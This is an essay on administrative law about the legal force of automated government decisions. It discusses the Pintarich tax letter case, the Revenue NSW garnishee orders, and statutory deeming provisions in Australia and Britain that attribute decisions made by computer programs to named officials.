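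As a cheaper answer for the Penalty Zone, Services Australia could investigate failures before the payment stops. It already investigates them afterwards, at a rate of roughly 670 a month during the period the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined. The Ombudsman recommended a similar change, ideally giving the person five days to get back in touch or give a reason before suspension. Some people would be paid for a few extra days after a real failure, but that seems a small cost when more than a quarter of the recorded failures were not upheld after a conversation with the person.

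In a tamper-evident log, each entry usually includes a code calculated from the entry before it, so altering an old entry makes the later codes wrong. Someone who controls the whole system might still be able to recalculate every code, so the agency should regularly send copies of the log to a body that its administrators do not control, such as an auditor. The log also has to record the right things. Fujitsu's record of log-ons would have been nearly useless to a subpostmaster even if nobody could tamper with it.

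Strict access controls can delay urgent repairs, such as when a system fails at midnight and the only engineer awake has no permission to fix it. Agencies can allow emergency access that expires within hours, provided someone else reviews every change the next day. Fujitsu had good reasons to repair branch data remotely, but it could have told the subpostmaster each time.

All of these controls depend on senior people wanting them to work. At USAID, two security officials tried to keep the DOGE team out of restricted areas, and the agency put both on leave. The Social Security official who objected to falsely recording people as dead also lost his position, and better software would not have protected any of the three.

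Technical staff should not be able to veto an elected government's instructions, because they have no more authority over foreign aid than DOGE did. But they can reasonably insist on a written order from the person who holds the power before they open the system or change a record. Signing one takes a minister a few minutes. If Rubio or his deputy had signed an order to close USAID's headquarters, the plaintiffs would have lost much of their Appointments Clause case, and nobody would have needed to ask Musk who made the decision.

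## What legal force does an output have if no authorised person decided it?

A written order from the person who holds the power settles who made a decision. Without one, a program may send a letter or take money from a bank account even though nobody with the power to do so has considered the case. Australian law has no single answer on what legal force such an output has. The leading case concerns a tax officer who filled in a template and did not read the letter it produced.

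### The tax letter nobody read

Joseph Pintarich filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) told him he owed $1,156,787.72, including about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the ATO to waive all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart who could waive interest in the name of a Deputy Commissioner. Celantano thought he could waive no more than $75,000, but that limit was only internal policy, and the law set no limit on his authority.

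The two men spoke by phone in early December. According to Celantano's note, he said that Pintarich had to pay the tax in full while the ATO considered the interest. Pintarich remembered him saying that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing to show his bank.

Celantano keyed some details into what he called a "template bulk issue letter", and a computer system generated the letter and sent it from another location. In the letter, which carried the Deputy Commissioner's name, the ATO agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 as a "payout figure" that included interest. That was $17,352.68 more than the tax and about $318,000 less than the whole debt. Celantano later could not explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter.

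Pintarich's bank relied on the letter to lend him money, and he paid on time. The ATO then said he still owed the rest of the interest. In August 2015 it told him the letter had been "issued in error", and in May 2016 it waived only part of what remained. Pintarich argued in court that the ATO had already used its power to waive the interest when it sent the letter in December 2014, and could not use it again to reach a less generous result.

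### Does a decision need someone to think about it?

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled against Pintarich by two judges to one. All three judges read the letter as he had, to mean that the lump sum would clear both the tax and the interest. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that nobody had decided to waive the interest. They said such a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but neither Celantano nor anyone else at the ATO had reached a conclusion about the interest.

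The majority took this test from Semunigus, a refugee case. A tribunal member had signed a decision and handed it to staff, and the applicant's adviser then sent in more material. The judges had to decide whether the decision was already final. The member had plainly reached a conclusion, so the judges had no reason to consider what happens when nobody has reached one.

Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought this made Semunigus a poor guide. He would have asked whether the officer's act was within the agency's normal practices, and whether "the world at large" would understand it as a decision. Celantano had the authority, the case was his, and he meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it and signs without checking. That official could not later disown the letter, and Kerr saw no reason to treat a letter produced by software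 differently. Under his test, people could still ignore a tax demand from an official with no authority over tax, such as a dog catcher. He also found it artificial for the ATO to stand by the half of the letter that gave Pintarich time to pay while saying the other half was not a decision.

The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought the situation "unlikely to arise very often". Kerr doubted that, and he was probably right, given how many letters agencies now produce from templates.

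The majority's view protects public money, because the government does not lose $318,000 by accident through a badly worded template. It can also help people who are refused. If a woman receives a template letter refusing her claim, but nobody has considered the claim, it is still open and the department must decide it. Kerr's view protects people who rely on official letters, including third parties such as Pintarich's bank. But it might leave the woman with a refusal that she has to challenge within a time limit.

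For letters that grant something, Kerr's approach seems fairer. The ATO chose the template and could have read the letter before sending it, and Pintarich could do neither. The ATO had a partial answer, because before he paid, it sent him three statements of account that still included the interest. It later said these should have warned him.

The High Court declined to hear a further appeal. The majority had applied both elements to one section of a tax Act, and accepted that they might not suit every legal issue. Some later accounts put the ruling more broadly. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), for instance, summarises the majority as requiring both elements for any "valid decision". On that reading, a fully automated system cannot make a decision unless a deeming provision treats its output as an official's own. The majority did not have to decide whether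 such a system can make a decision, because Celantano had operated the computer.

### Revenue NSW takes money from bank accounts

The mental-process requirement mattered far more to Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and fines for the state of New South Wales. If someone does not pay a fine, the agency can issue a garnishee order, which makes a bank hand over money from the person's account without warning. In the past, only courts could make these orders.

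The NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021) records that the agency issued 6,905 garnishee orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. The later orders far outnumbered the people they covered, about 237,548, because the system often tried one bank after another until it found an account. Some people learned about an order when they could not pay for their groceries.

From January 2016 a program chose whom to pursue by applying more than 130 business rules to a database of unpaid fines. Each night the system sent the four major banks a file that typically held thousands of names, and no official approved the orders. In August 2016 Revenue NSW began telling banks to leave a minimum balance, which was then $447.70. In September 2018 it added a machine-learned model to exclude people likely to be vulnerable. These changes made the orders less harsh, but the system still issued them without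 anyone deciding to make them.

In October 2020 two barristers, James Emmett SC and Myles Pulsford, advised the Ombudsman that this had been unlawful. Under the Fines Act 1996, the Commissioner of Fines Administration, or a public servant acting under the Commissioner's delegation or authority, may make an order "only if satisfied" that the Act allows enforcement against the individual. Until March 2019 no person was involved, so nobody had been satisfied of this. Nor had anyone chosen between a garnishee order, seizing property and placing a charge on land, as counsel thought the Act required. They cited the Pintarich majority to support their view that a decision generally involves a mental process.

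*Statement from Revenue CEO Scott Johnston* stresses that people receive at least three notices over 90 days before the agency considers an order. This reasonably answers the complaint that orders come without warning, but not counsel's objection, because a person can receive any number of notices without an official ever deciding to take the money.

### A green light for 7,386 people

Revenue NSW added a human step in March 2019, after the Ombudsman questioned whether the system was lawful. Each day an officer received a single report on everyone the program had selected, with a traffic light for each rule. One light was green if everyone on the list was within the permitted ages, and another was green if nobody on it was known to be dead. If all the lights were green, the officer approved the whole list. The list for 23 March 2020 had 7,386 people.

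The program had already applied the same rules when it chose the names, so the lights should always have been green and almost always were, as the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024) points out. A red light would usually have meant a coding error.

Counsel accepted that the right person was now making the orders, at least formally, but doubted that the officer was doing more than passing on the program's conclusion. They did not object in principle to deciding thousands of these cases at once. An officer might reasonably conclude that nothing in the individual files would change the outcome, but would have to consider what kind of information those files contained.

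Revenue NSW had not sought legal advice, because it believed the new step had removed any doubt. After counsel's opinion it revised the report twice. By March 2022 the report explained what each light meant, and the officer had to tick a box confirming that they had read and understood it and were satisfied that the Act authorised enforcement. Counsel advised in 2023 that even this was not enough. The state's Solicitor General disagreed, and the Ombudsman, Paul Miller, followed the Solicitor General in his April 2024 findings.

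| Period | Who approved the orders | The Ombudsman's finding |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to March 2019 | Nobody | Contrary to law |
| March 2019 to March 2022 | An officer looking at traffic lights | "Wrong", but not shown to be unlawful |
| Since March 2022 | An officer who also ticks a box to confirm the legal basis | No adverse finding |

Miller could not call the middle period unlawful because the officers might have been properly considering what they approved. Revenue NSW said they were trained and understood the report, and he had no direct evidence to the contrary. But he criticised the system for failing to give officers a clear and complete basis for a decision and failing to fully record that they had made one.

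This shows how awkward the mental-process requirement is to apply. Whether 7,386 orders were lawful depends on what one officer was thinking that day, and the main evidence in the current system is a ticked box. The Solicitor General thought a court would probably infer from the tick that the officer had read and understood the report, and that anyone who said otherwise would have to prove it. A person with an unpaid fine has almost no way to do that, because the record is the same whether or not the officer read the report.

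The Solicitor General also reasoned that Parliament probably did not want officers to consider other kinds of enforcement in every case, given how many decisions they had to make. The NSW Ombudsman warned that this reasoning could become circular. Revenue NSW makes so many of these decisions only because it automated them, and Parliament could not have had those numbers in mind in 1996.

The NSW Government announced that Revenue NSW would carry out all of Miller's recommendations, which included clearer instructions to banks, better handling of submissions from people with unpaid fines, and public information on how to challenge an order. Miller did not recommend that the agency return the money it had taken unlawfully, even though it had issued about 1.5 million orders in 2017–18 alone.

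### What a person can do about it

An invalid order has no legal force, but Revenue NSW could keep the money because the people concerned still owed their fines. Miller thought a court challenge unlikely because anyone who got the money back would still have to pay the fine.

Counsel also advised that a court will normally treat a decision as invalid only if the breach was material. A breach is usually material if following the law could have produced a different result, and the person challenging the decision must prove this. That would be difficult where the Fines Act required some form of enforcement anyway. Counsel thought a person could also ask the Local Court to order repayment, which it may do if it considers this "appropriate". No court has ruled on the system, so the findings against it rest on legal opinions and the Ombudsman's own judgement.

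Much depends on whether an output is an invalid decision or no decision at all.

| Legal status of the output | Can the agency decide again? | What the affected person can do |
|---|---|---|
| No decision, as with the interest in Pintarich | Yes, because the request is still open | Ask a court to make the agency decide |
| Invalid decision | Sometimes, even before a court has ruled | Ask a court to set it aside; until then, banks and others will probably act on it |
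| Valid decision that someone regrets | Usually only if the statute allows it | Seek a review of the merits, if one is available |

The ATO argued only that it had made no decision about the interest. It could have argued instead that Celantano had made a decision containing a serious legal error. In Bhardwaj (2002) the High Court accepted that a tribunal could treat such a decision as having no effect and decide again. Kerr pointed out that the ATO had chosen not to rely on this argument. His approach would therefore not protect every taxpayer who gets a mistaken letter, since an agency might still show that the mistake made the decision invalid.

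Calling an output "no decision" could also make it harder to challenge. The main federal statute on judicial review, the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, deals mostly with "decisions". If a program's output doesn't count as a decision because nobody thought about it, the most careless process could get the least scrutiny. This argument is serious but not settled law. The Federal Court of Australia said that cases about which decisions are reviewable gave little help in deciding whether the ATO had used its power, so "decision" may not mean the same thing in both contexts. The 1977 Act also covers some conduct before a decision and failures to decide, and the Constitution separately allows the High Court to make orders against federal officers. A claimant will probably find some route to court, but may have to choose it before knowing whether the agency will say that it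 made a decision.

People who relied on the output are in a weaker position. During the appeal, the judges asked whether Pintarich wanted to argue that the letter was a contract, or that the ATO was estopped, meaning barred from going back on a statement he had relied on. He did, but the court refused to hear either argument because he had not raised it at trial, where the ATO might have called other evidence. Estoppel might have failed anyway, because Australian courts are generally reluctant to let it stop an official from using a statutory power. If they did, an official's mistaken promise could override an Act of Parliament.

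In 2016, the ATO waived part of the interest Pintarich owed, partly because the letter had misled him into borrowing. The bank was not a party to the case, though Kerr noted that it might have made a loan it would otherwise have refused.

### Could the de facto officer doctrine help?

An older rule, the de facto officer doctrine, protects people who deal with someone wrongly believed to hold a public office. It lets a court uphold that person's official acts despite a defective appointment. In Coppard v Customs and Excise Commissioners (2003), for example, a judge had heard a High Court case in England without the authorisation he needed. The Court of Appeal upheld his judgment because he and everyone else had believed he was authorised. The court added that the doctrine would not cover a judge who knew he was not.

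The doctrine exists because the public cannot inspect every official's appointment papers. That reason applies fairly well to automated letters, since Pintarich could not inspect the ATO's templates either.

Even so, the doctrine can make up for a missing appointment but has never been a way to make up for a missing decision, which is the defect here. Celantano had the power to waive the interest but had not decided to use it. The Commissioner of Fines Administration likewise had the power to make garnishee orders but took no part in the automated ones.

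The program could hardly be the de facto officer either. In Norton v Shelby County (1886), the US Supreme Court refused to enforce bonds that a board of county commissioners had issued, because the law that created the board was unconstitutional. The court said that nobody can be the de facto holder of an office that does not exist. No statute creates an office for a payment calculator, and nobody who receives its letters believes anyone appointed it.

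Judges developed the doctrine and could in theory extend it to software, but no Australian court appears to have done so. An extended doctrine might have helped Pintarich, but it might also have upheld more than a million garnishee orders that nobody had decided to make. A version that helped only the recipients of official letters would amount to estoppel and face the same objection.

American law has a partial safeguard. In Ryder v United States (1995), the Supreme Court refused to apply the de facto officer doctrine against a man who had objected in time to the way his appeal judges were appointed. This safeguard would be little use to someone who first learns of an order when a shop declines their card, and who may never learn that a program made it.

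The doctrine fits some unauthorised users better than it fits a computer. An officer who moves to the training branch on Monday may still be able to approve a claim on Tuesday. The claimant has every reason to think she holds the power, and she may think so too. A court might well uphold the approval, but only by analogy, because her appointment to the training branch is valid and the job does not include this power. The minister who signed Gerry Adams's internment order also held a genuine office, but the order was invalid because the Secretary of State had not considered it.

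An IT officer who runs 40,000 claims under an unapproved rule has a much weaker case. Claimants do not know the officer exists, so they do not mistake the officer for the decision-maker, and the officer presumably knows that deciding claims is someone else's job. If the department wants to keep the results, the safer course is for a delegate to consider the claims and decide them properly. That would give the department a lawful basis for later payments, but it would not ordinarily justify having already withheld money.

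## What do deeming provisions say, and what problem do they solve?

Parliament can enact a deeming provision, a clause that treats a decision made by a computer program as the decision of a named office-holder. A department can then rely on automated results without asking a delegate to decide every claim again.

Two early Australian deeming provisions cover welfare payments and visas. According to the Attorney-General's Department, a debt-recovery Act that received royal assent in June 2001 added section 6A to the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. LSJ's *Computer says no* reports that Parliament added section 495A to the Migration Act 1958 in the same year.

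### What the words cover

Under section 6A, "the Secretary may arrange for the use, under the Secretary's control, of computer programs" wherever social security law lets the Secretary make decisions. A program's decision under such an arrangement "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary" (quoted in Lloyd and Musgrove, 2021, *Automated decision-making and administrative law*).

Section 495A of the *Migration Act 1958* gives the Minister a similar power over more kinds of action. The June 2026 version on the Federal Register of Legislation lets the Minister arrange for programs to make decisions, exercise powers, comply with obligations, or do "anything else related" to these. The law then treats the Minister as having done whatever the program did.

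Neither section requires the Secretary or Minister to put an arrangement in writing, publish it or record which version of the program it covers. If the woman with the three-week payslip asks whether an arrangement covered the program that set her rate, the department may have no single document to show her.

The difference in scope matters when a program settles only part of a case. Calculating a claimant's fortnightly income, for example, might not count as a "decision", so section 6A might not treat the program's result as the Secretary's. A similar step in a visa application, such as checking that a form is complete, would fall under section 495A because it relates to a decision.

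Section 495A applies only to the "designated migration law", which includes the main rules on applying for and granting visas. That definition excludes section 48B, which lets the Minister personally allow someone to apply again for protection. But the Minister can add other provisions of the Act or regulations through a legislative instrument, and so extend the range of decisions a computer makes in the Minister's name.

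The phrase "taken to" creates a legal fiction. Everyone must proceed as though the Minister had decided the application, even if the Minister was unaware of it when the program ran. Under section 495A of the Migration Act, no person has to make a decision on the application. The Act is stricter with human delegates. Under section 497, a delegate who grants visas may leave all the preparatory work to other staff but must still take a decision "in each case".

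The fiction determines who made the decision, but not whether it was lawful. Section 271(5) of the Migration Act defines a program as functioning correctly if its outcomes comply with the Act and regulations and would be valid if the Minister had reached them without a computer. That definition would be pointless if attributing an outcome to the Minister were enough to make it valid.

### What attribution achieves

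A deeming provision treats an official as having made the decisions of the programs it covers, even if nobody has thought about the case. This avoids the problem in Pintarich, where the majority held that a decision requires a mental process. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The use of artificial intelligence or automated processes* links the growing number of these provisions to the risk that courts would otherwise declare automated decisions invalid.

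The clause also overcomes the objection that an official cannot pass a statutory power to a machine. The law treats the decision as the Secretary's own, so the Secretary has not passed the power to anyone or anything else. Lord Greene reached the same result for officials in Carltona, but he relied on ministers choosing suitable people and answering for them. For programs, the result rests simply on the enactment of section 6A.

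If Perry is right that authority to use automated systems should be express, a country with broad delegation laws may still need a separate provision for computer programs. The University of Otago's *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* (2019), a presentation on New Zealand public law, lists three of the country's statutes that contain general delegation provisions, so that individual public bodies don't need their own. It then quotes section 495A, which deals expressly with computers.

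Attribution can also help someone challenge what a program did. The Australian migration lawyer Levingston (2014), in *DIBP administrative decisions by computer*, gives the example of a 31-year-old who wants another working holiday visa but cannot complete the online form because she is not under 30. In his view, the age limit was a test for granting the visa and did not prevent her from making a valid application. Since section 495A treats the program's acts as the Minister's, she could ask a court to order the department to accept the application.

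Levingston expects the department to argue that her case is futile because it would have to refuse her anyway. But a refusal can be useful, since she may be able to take it to a tribunal and later ask the Minister to intervene. His argument is one practitioner's opinion, and he cites no case in which it succeeded. Still, it shows why the wider wording of section 495A matters, because a form that stops someone applying may never produce anything that looks like a decision. A welfare claimant blocked in the same way would get less help from section 6A.

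Finally, the clause identifies an office that has to answer for the program. In 2012 Senator Cash asked the immigration department what legal authority it had to rely on a computer program for SkillSelect, which invites skilled workers to apply for visas. The department replied, in the Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012), that the Minister's power to issue invitations came under the designated migration law, so section 495A applied. The senator did not have to find out who had written the program before asking about it. But the answer, only a few lines long, repeated that the program had to be "under the Minister's control" without explaining how the Minister controlled it.

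### Does the office-holder have to be in control?

Both sections attribute a program's decisions to the office-holder when the program makes them under a permitted arrangement, and a permitted arrangement is one for using the program under the office-holder's control. On a strict reading, the program's decisions are therefore the Secretary's only if the Secretary controls it.

A looser reading treats the phrase as a description. Departments answer to their secretaries, so any program a department runs is under the Secretary's control in the ordinary official sense. The phrase could also be read as a requirement for setting up the arrangement. The Secretary would then need control at the start, but decisions would still be attributed to the Secretary if that control later lapsed.

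The choice of reading would matter if an IT officer recalculated 40,000 claims under a rule that nobody had approved. On the strict reading, the new rates might not count as anyone's decisions. On the looser reading, they would count as the Secretary's, and the Secretary would have to defend or correct them. If control matters only at the start, the answer depends on whether the original arrangement covered the officer's altered program, which would be hard to establish if nobody wrote the arrangement down.

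One reason to prefer the strict reading is that, on the looser one, Parliament could have deleted the words "under the Secretary's control" without changing anything. Section 101B of the National Health Act 1953, which covers pharmaceutical benefits, also suggests that control means more than official responsibility. The section, as set out in AustLII's *National Health Act 1953*, lets the Minister arrange for programs "under the Secretary's control", but the law attributes the result to the Minister, as the "responsible person". If control simply meant responsibility, it would be odd to give it to someone else. This is only modest support, because section 101B belongs to a different Act and Parliament wrote it many years after the other two provisions.

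The main argument against the strict reading is that thousands of people could lose visas or payments because of a departmental failure they had no means of discovering. Courts are reluctant to assume that Parliament intended such a result.

Section 495B of the Migration Act also lets the Minister replace some results of a program that was not functioning correctly, and it still describes the original results as decisions made under a section 495A arrangement. A program can therefore be under the Minister's control without always producing the result the Minister intended. But a program with a faulty rule is different from one that follows instructions from someone with no authority to give them.

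The most sensible reading may be that the office-holder must be able to decide, at least through staff who follow instructions, whether the program runs and which rules it applies. Isolated errors would not prevent the program's decisions from being attributed to the office-holder, but a lasting inability to stop or change the program might. DEWR would then have had difficulty defending that attribution for the 45 people whose payments its system cancelled after a delegate had ordered a pause.

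No Australian court appears to have ruled on what the control phrase requires. In 2019 Perry expected that courts would have to interpret these provisions as disputes arose. They cannot do so in advance because an Australian court can interpret a statute only when a dispute concerns someone's immediate right, duty or liability (Huggins, *Addressing Disconnection*, 2021).

Few people would have a reason to bring this dispute. A woman given the wrong rate can usually succeed by showing that the Act requires a different figure, without proving who controlled the computer. The department has no reason to raise it either, because it benefits from the attribution.

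Section 488 of the Migration Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, for an unauthorised person to alter a program connected with the records of who enters and leaves the country. Section 495A has no similar rule for programs that decide visa applications, although general laws against computer misuse may apply.

### Replacing a wrong result

Some deeming provisions come with a substitution power, which lets a person replace the computer's decision with their own. The power in section 495B of the Migration Act is narrow. The Minister may substitute a decision only after an officer signs a certificate stating that the program was not functioning correctly in relation to the original decision. The new decision must be made under the same provision and be more favourable to the applicant. The Minister has no duty to consider making one.

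"Functioning correctly" is a legal test here. A program that runs exactly as its designers intended still fails it if they misread the Act. An IT officer can confirm that the software followed its business rules, but only someone who understands migration law can certify that its outcomes were lawful.

The certificate can also work against an applicant. If an officer certifies that the program was functioning correctly, courts and the tribunal must treat that as evidence that its outcomes complied with the law unless other evidence contradicts it. A court would still decide for itself what the Act means. But the applicant may know only that the program refused the visa, and so may struggle to show that it got a fact wrong or applied a rule the department has never published.

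Section 101B of the National Health Act requires no certificate. The responsible person can replace a decision if satisfied that it is "incorrect", and the new decision need not favour the person concerned. Where the Minister made the arrangement, the Minister can replace a decision, but the Secretary controls the program that produces later ones. They would need to tell each other what they had found so that both the individual case and the rule could be corrected.

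The Australian Privacy Foundation, a campaign group, opposed the section while it was still a Bill. In *The Imminent Threat of Automated Government* (2017), it objected that the government had presented the clause as a measure for minor administrative matters when it covered far more. The section's text supports that complaint, since it allows programs to exercise any of the relevant powers and comply with any of the obligations. The group also called the clause the "thin end of the wedge", but did not discuss who would be responsible for the results or whether the power to replace them was adequate.

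Drafting advice has favoured a broader power to substitute decisions. In its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel expected new provisions to let the person who arranges for a system's use replace a decision that is "not the correct or preferable one".

In a hypothetical case, a program can approve an application for six or twelve months, and its rules always give six. Either period is lawful, but twelve months would suit one applicant much better. Under a clause like section 495B, the Minister could not change the result because the program functioned correctly. Under one like section 101B, it is doubtful whether a lawful but unhelpful result is "incorrect". The 2025 wording would clearly allow the change. This difference matters most for discretionary decisions, where a program's result can be lawful but poor.

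### The British formula

In Britain, section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* allows an officer acting under the Secretary of State's authority, or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", to make decisions that belong to the Secretary of State. The section covers most of the main benefits, including universal credit, as well as child support. Northern Ireland has an almost identical provision, headed *Use of computers*.

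This formula allows a computer, as well as an officer, to decide for the Secretary of State, without treating the computer's decision as one made by a person. In effect, it extends the Carltona principle to machines by legislation.

A department may find it easier to prove responsibility than control, because it can point to somebody's job description. But a claimant learns less from that about who determined the result. A manager can be responsible for keeping a benefits system running without having authority over its rules or knowing how it treats a payslip with no start date. A court might read "operation" to include the rules the computer applies, but the section does not expressly require the responsible officer to understand or approve them.

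The British section also provides that if a contractor serving the Secretary of State may make a particular decision, so may a computer that the contractor is responsible for operating. This does not give a company that only hosts the department's software the power to decide claims. Sections 6A and 495A do not mention contractors. Whether a program on a supplier's computers is under the Secretary's or Minister's control probably depends on the contract and on what the department can do in practice.

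| Provision | Who arranges for the program | Who controls it or is responsible for it | Who the law treats as deciding | Power to replace the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security (Administration) Act, section 6A | Secretary | Secretary | Secretary | None in the section |
| Migration Act, sections 495A and 495B | Minister | Minister | Minister | Only after a certificate that the program was not functioning correctly, and only in the applicant's favour |
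| National Health Act, section 101B, for the Minister's powers | Minister | Secretary | Minister | Yes, if the Minister is satisfied that the result is incorrect |
| UK Social Security Act 1998, section 2 | Not specified | An officer or, for some decisions, a service provider | The computer itself may make the Secretary of State's decision | None in the section |

### What drafters are told to include

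The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the Australian government's bills, has a guidance note to help departments prepare their instructions. The note is not official policy, but it is a good guide to what a department should consider before asking for a new deeming provision.

The November 2025 edition distinguished the power to arrange for a system from control of that system. The legislation had to specify who could arrange for the system, and would usually also specify who controlled it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel observed that the same person would very often do both, but that a Minister might arrange for a system that the Secretary controlled.

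It also described duties that would make control easier to check. The person arranging for the system would usually have to take reasonable steps to ensure that its decisions were ones a human could validly make. Good practice included publishing the arrangement, the decisions it covered and the measures for checking quality. The person controlling the system should tell people when the system had decided their case. If the power to make these arrangements could be delegated at all, only suitably senior officials should receive it.

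Some of this already appears in legislation. The Attorney-General's Department points to a 2024 Act that sets up a register of the sender names shown on text messages. When the communications regulator arranges for automated decisions under that Act, its chair must publish that the arrangement exists and which provisions it covers. Someone who wants to know whether an arrangement applied to their case at least has somewhere to look, unlike a claimant under section 6A.

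The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), updated in March, is shorter than the earlier edition but keeps the rule that a computer needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. A natural person, identified by position or title, must still have ultimate responsibility, usually through a clause that treats the decision as theirs. Both editions suggest a Minister, a senior official such as a Secretary, or an organisation with its own legal personality. The last suggestion is slightly confusing because such an organisation is not a natural person.

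The March edition omits the passages on who controls the system, what an agency should publish, when it should notify people and who may be delegated the power to make arrangements. It also no longer states that a provision is expected to include a power to substitute decisions, though departments should still consider how any such power would fit with ordinary review. It states that new provisions should include transparency requirements and safeguards, and refers departments to the Attorney-General's Department for the current ones. Departments must consult the Attorney-General's Department before giving drafting instructions for such a provision.

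A department that consults may therefore receive the same advice as before, or stricter advice. But the March note itself states that a new clause must name a responsible person, and does not say whether that person, or anyone else, should control the program.

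## Are deeming provisions enough?

Naming a responsible official does not give that official any say over the program. Whether a deeming provision is enough therefore depends on what people want from it. They may want an author for the decision, a valid decision, actual control over the computer, or someone who must answer for the result. A careful official who decides a case in person provides all four, which may be why people tend to assume that a deeming provision does too.

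The parliamentary record gives little guidance on which of these Parliament wanted. Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, identified 35 federal instruments that let computers make decisions, most of them through a short two-part section. They found that most of these clauses had passed with little or no debate, often inside large bills about other things. The explanatory memorandum for the Paid Parental Leave Act 2010 was unusual in giving a purpose. It said the clause made a computer's decision "subject to review by deeming it to be a decision by the Secretary". Jobberns and Guihot think this may have misled Parliament, because it left out part of the section's effect.

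### An author for the decision

Deeming provisions are good at attributing an automated decision to an official. The administrative law scholar Paul Daly, in *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, doubts that they achieve much, but accepts that they undercut the argument that a machine's decision is no decision at all. This helps claimants because, after Pintarich, an agency could hope to escape one form of judicial review by removing people from the process altogether. Ng and colleagues, quoted by Huggins, called this a "perverse incentive". If the law treats the output as the Secretary's decision, the agency gains much less by removing people.

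It also matters whom a deeming provision names as the decision-maker. The Constitution lets the High Court review the acts of an "officer of the Commonwealth", which courts have taken to mean a natural person with a formal appointment. Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era*, argue that a clause naming the Secretary may keep this form of review available. The Business Names Registration Act 2011, however, treats a program's decision as that of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission. It mentions no individual and does not require anyone to control the program. An applicant might therefore find that the Commission, like the computer, does not count as an officer. Ng and colleagues think the High Court might refuse to read its power so narrowly, but they regard the question as open.

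A deeming provision could even make a challenge harder where the legal test depends on the decision-maker's state of mind. The rule against bias asks whether the decision-maker was impartial, or would appear so to a fair observer. In Hot Holdings v Creasy, the High Court held that a decision is not necessarily tainted when someone who supplied information for it had an interest in the result. Huggins expects courts to reason similarly about programmers, who may seem too distant from the authorised official for their prejudices to count. On that reasoning, a decision produced by a prejudiced programmer's rule would count as impartial, because the deeming provision attributes it to a Secretary who has never heard of the applicant. The applicant could still object that the rule relied on something irrelevant, but would first have to find out what the rule was.

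Perry accurately called these clauses "highly artificial constructs", but that alone is not a decisive objection, since the law also treats companies as persons and an official's decision as the minister's. The artificiality causes trouble mainly when people use the clauses to answer questions other than who made the decision.

### A valid decision

Attributing a program's decision to the Secretary does not make a wrong result lawful. If a program spreads the income of the woman with the three-week payslip in a way the Act forbids, she is in the same position as if the Secretary had made that mistake by hand.

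This is Daly's main reason for calling the usefulness of such provisions "somewhat questionable". Even with statutory authority to automate, a decision-maker must comply with the rest of administrative law. Perry also treated authority to use a computer as a separate problem from whether its program states the law accurately. The second problem keeps returning because an amendment can make a correct program wrong, and Parliament amended the Social Security Act 1991 about once a month on average between 2013 and 2017, according to figures Huggins cites. Section 6A still applies to a program that has become wrong in this way.

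Jobberns and Guihot write that the clauses put lawfulness "beyond doubt", borrowing a phrase from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guidance. The clauses do give authority to use a computer, but the phrase would badly mislead a department that took it to cover the results as well.

Deeming provisions are harder to apply to discretionary decisions. Many Acts require the decision-maker to be "satisfied" of something or leave them a choice, and it is unclear whether a deeming provision attributes that satisfaction or choice to the Secretary along with the decision. Jobberns and Guihot report that the legal scholar Will Bateman argues ordinary principles of interpretation would give deeming provisions primacy. A court that agreed might hold that Parliament had supplied by law any mental process the decision required. Ng and colleagues think section 495A of the Migration Act is broad enough to let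 a program apply a "public interest" test for temporary bridging visas. A parliamentary human rights committee raised concerns about this. The Minister replied that departmental programs did not exercise his personal powers, but his reply described current practice and did not limit the section.

The opposing argument starts from the rule against "fettering", which requires officials to consider individual circumstances and not apply a policy blindly. Sales, speaking about English law, suggested that automating a discretionary power may be unlawful if the person who holds the power does not oversee its use. A deeming provision does not obviously solve this problem, because treating the computer's decision as the Secretary's may only mean that the Secretary applied the policy blindly.

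A court could reasonably accept part of each argument. Parliament can require that the Secretary be treated as having reached a conclusion. The same words can much less naturally be read to mean that someone weighed a claimant's illness when the program had no field for it. The payment cancellations under section 42AF(2), which were unlawful even though section 6A applied, are an easy case because nothing weighed the person's circumstances. A program that asked about those circumstances and gave them some weight would be a harder case, and no Australian court appears to have decided one.

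A department that finds discretion inconvenient can also ask Parliament to replace it with a fixed rule. The program's results would then be lawful, but Perry warned that they might be unfair.

### Actual control

A statute can require the Secretary to control a program, but it cannot give them the ability to read the code or a contract that requires the supplier to fix it. Under the child support Acts, the department's Secretary arranges for the program, the Registrar controls it, and the law treats its decisions as the Registrar's. The Registrar works for the same department, so to stop the program they might have to overrule an arrangement made by their own boss.

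Deeming provisions probably encourage some control, since an official who must answer for every result has a reason to find out how the program works. But the law attributes the decision to the Secretary whether they have studied the rules or never seen them, and the consequences of a bad rule may not appear for years, when someone else holds the job. The incentive is only as strong as the Secretary's expectation that somebody will find the error and blame them for it.

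### Someone to answer for the result

Holding an official to account requires a person to question and a useful answer. A deeming provision supplies the person.

In Doody, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary who set a prisoner's minimum term had to show "how his mind is working". A Secretary who is only deemed to have decided a claim has no such thinking to show. This need not matter much for a fixed-rule system, because the department can produce the rule and the facts it used, which may explain the decision better than an official's memory would. With a machine-learned system, the department may have nothing comparable to produce. Courts are already reluctant to accept reasons that officials produce after the event. Sales thinks courts should be especially careful when the official accountable for an automated system cannot personally explain why it reached a decision.

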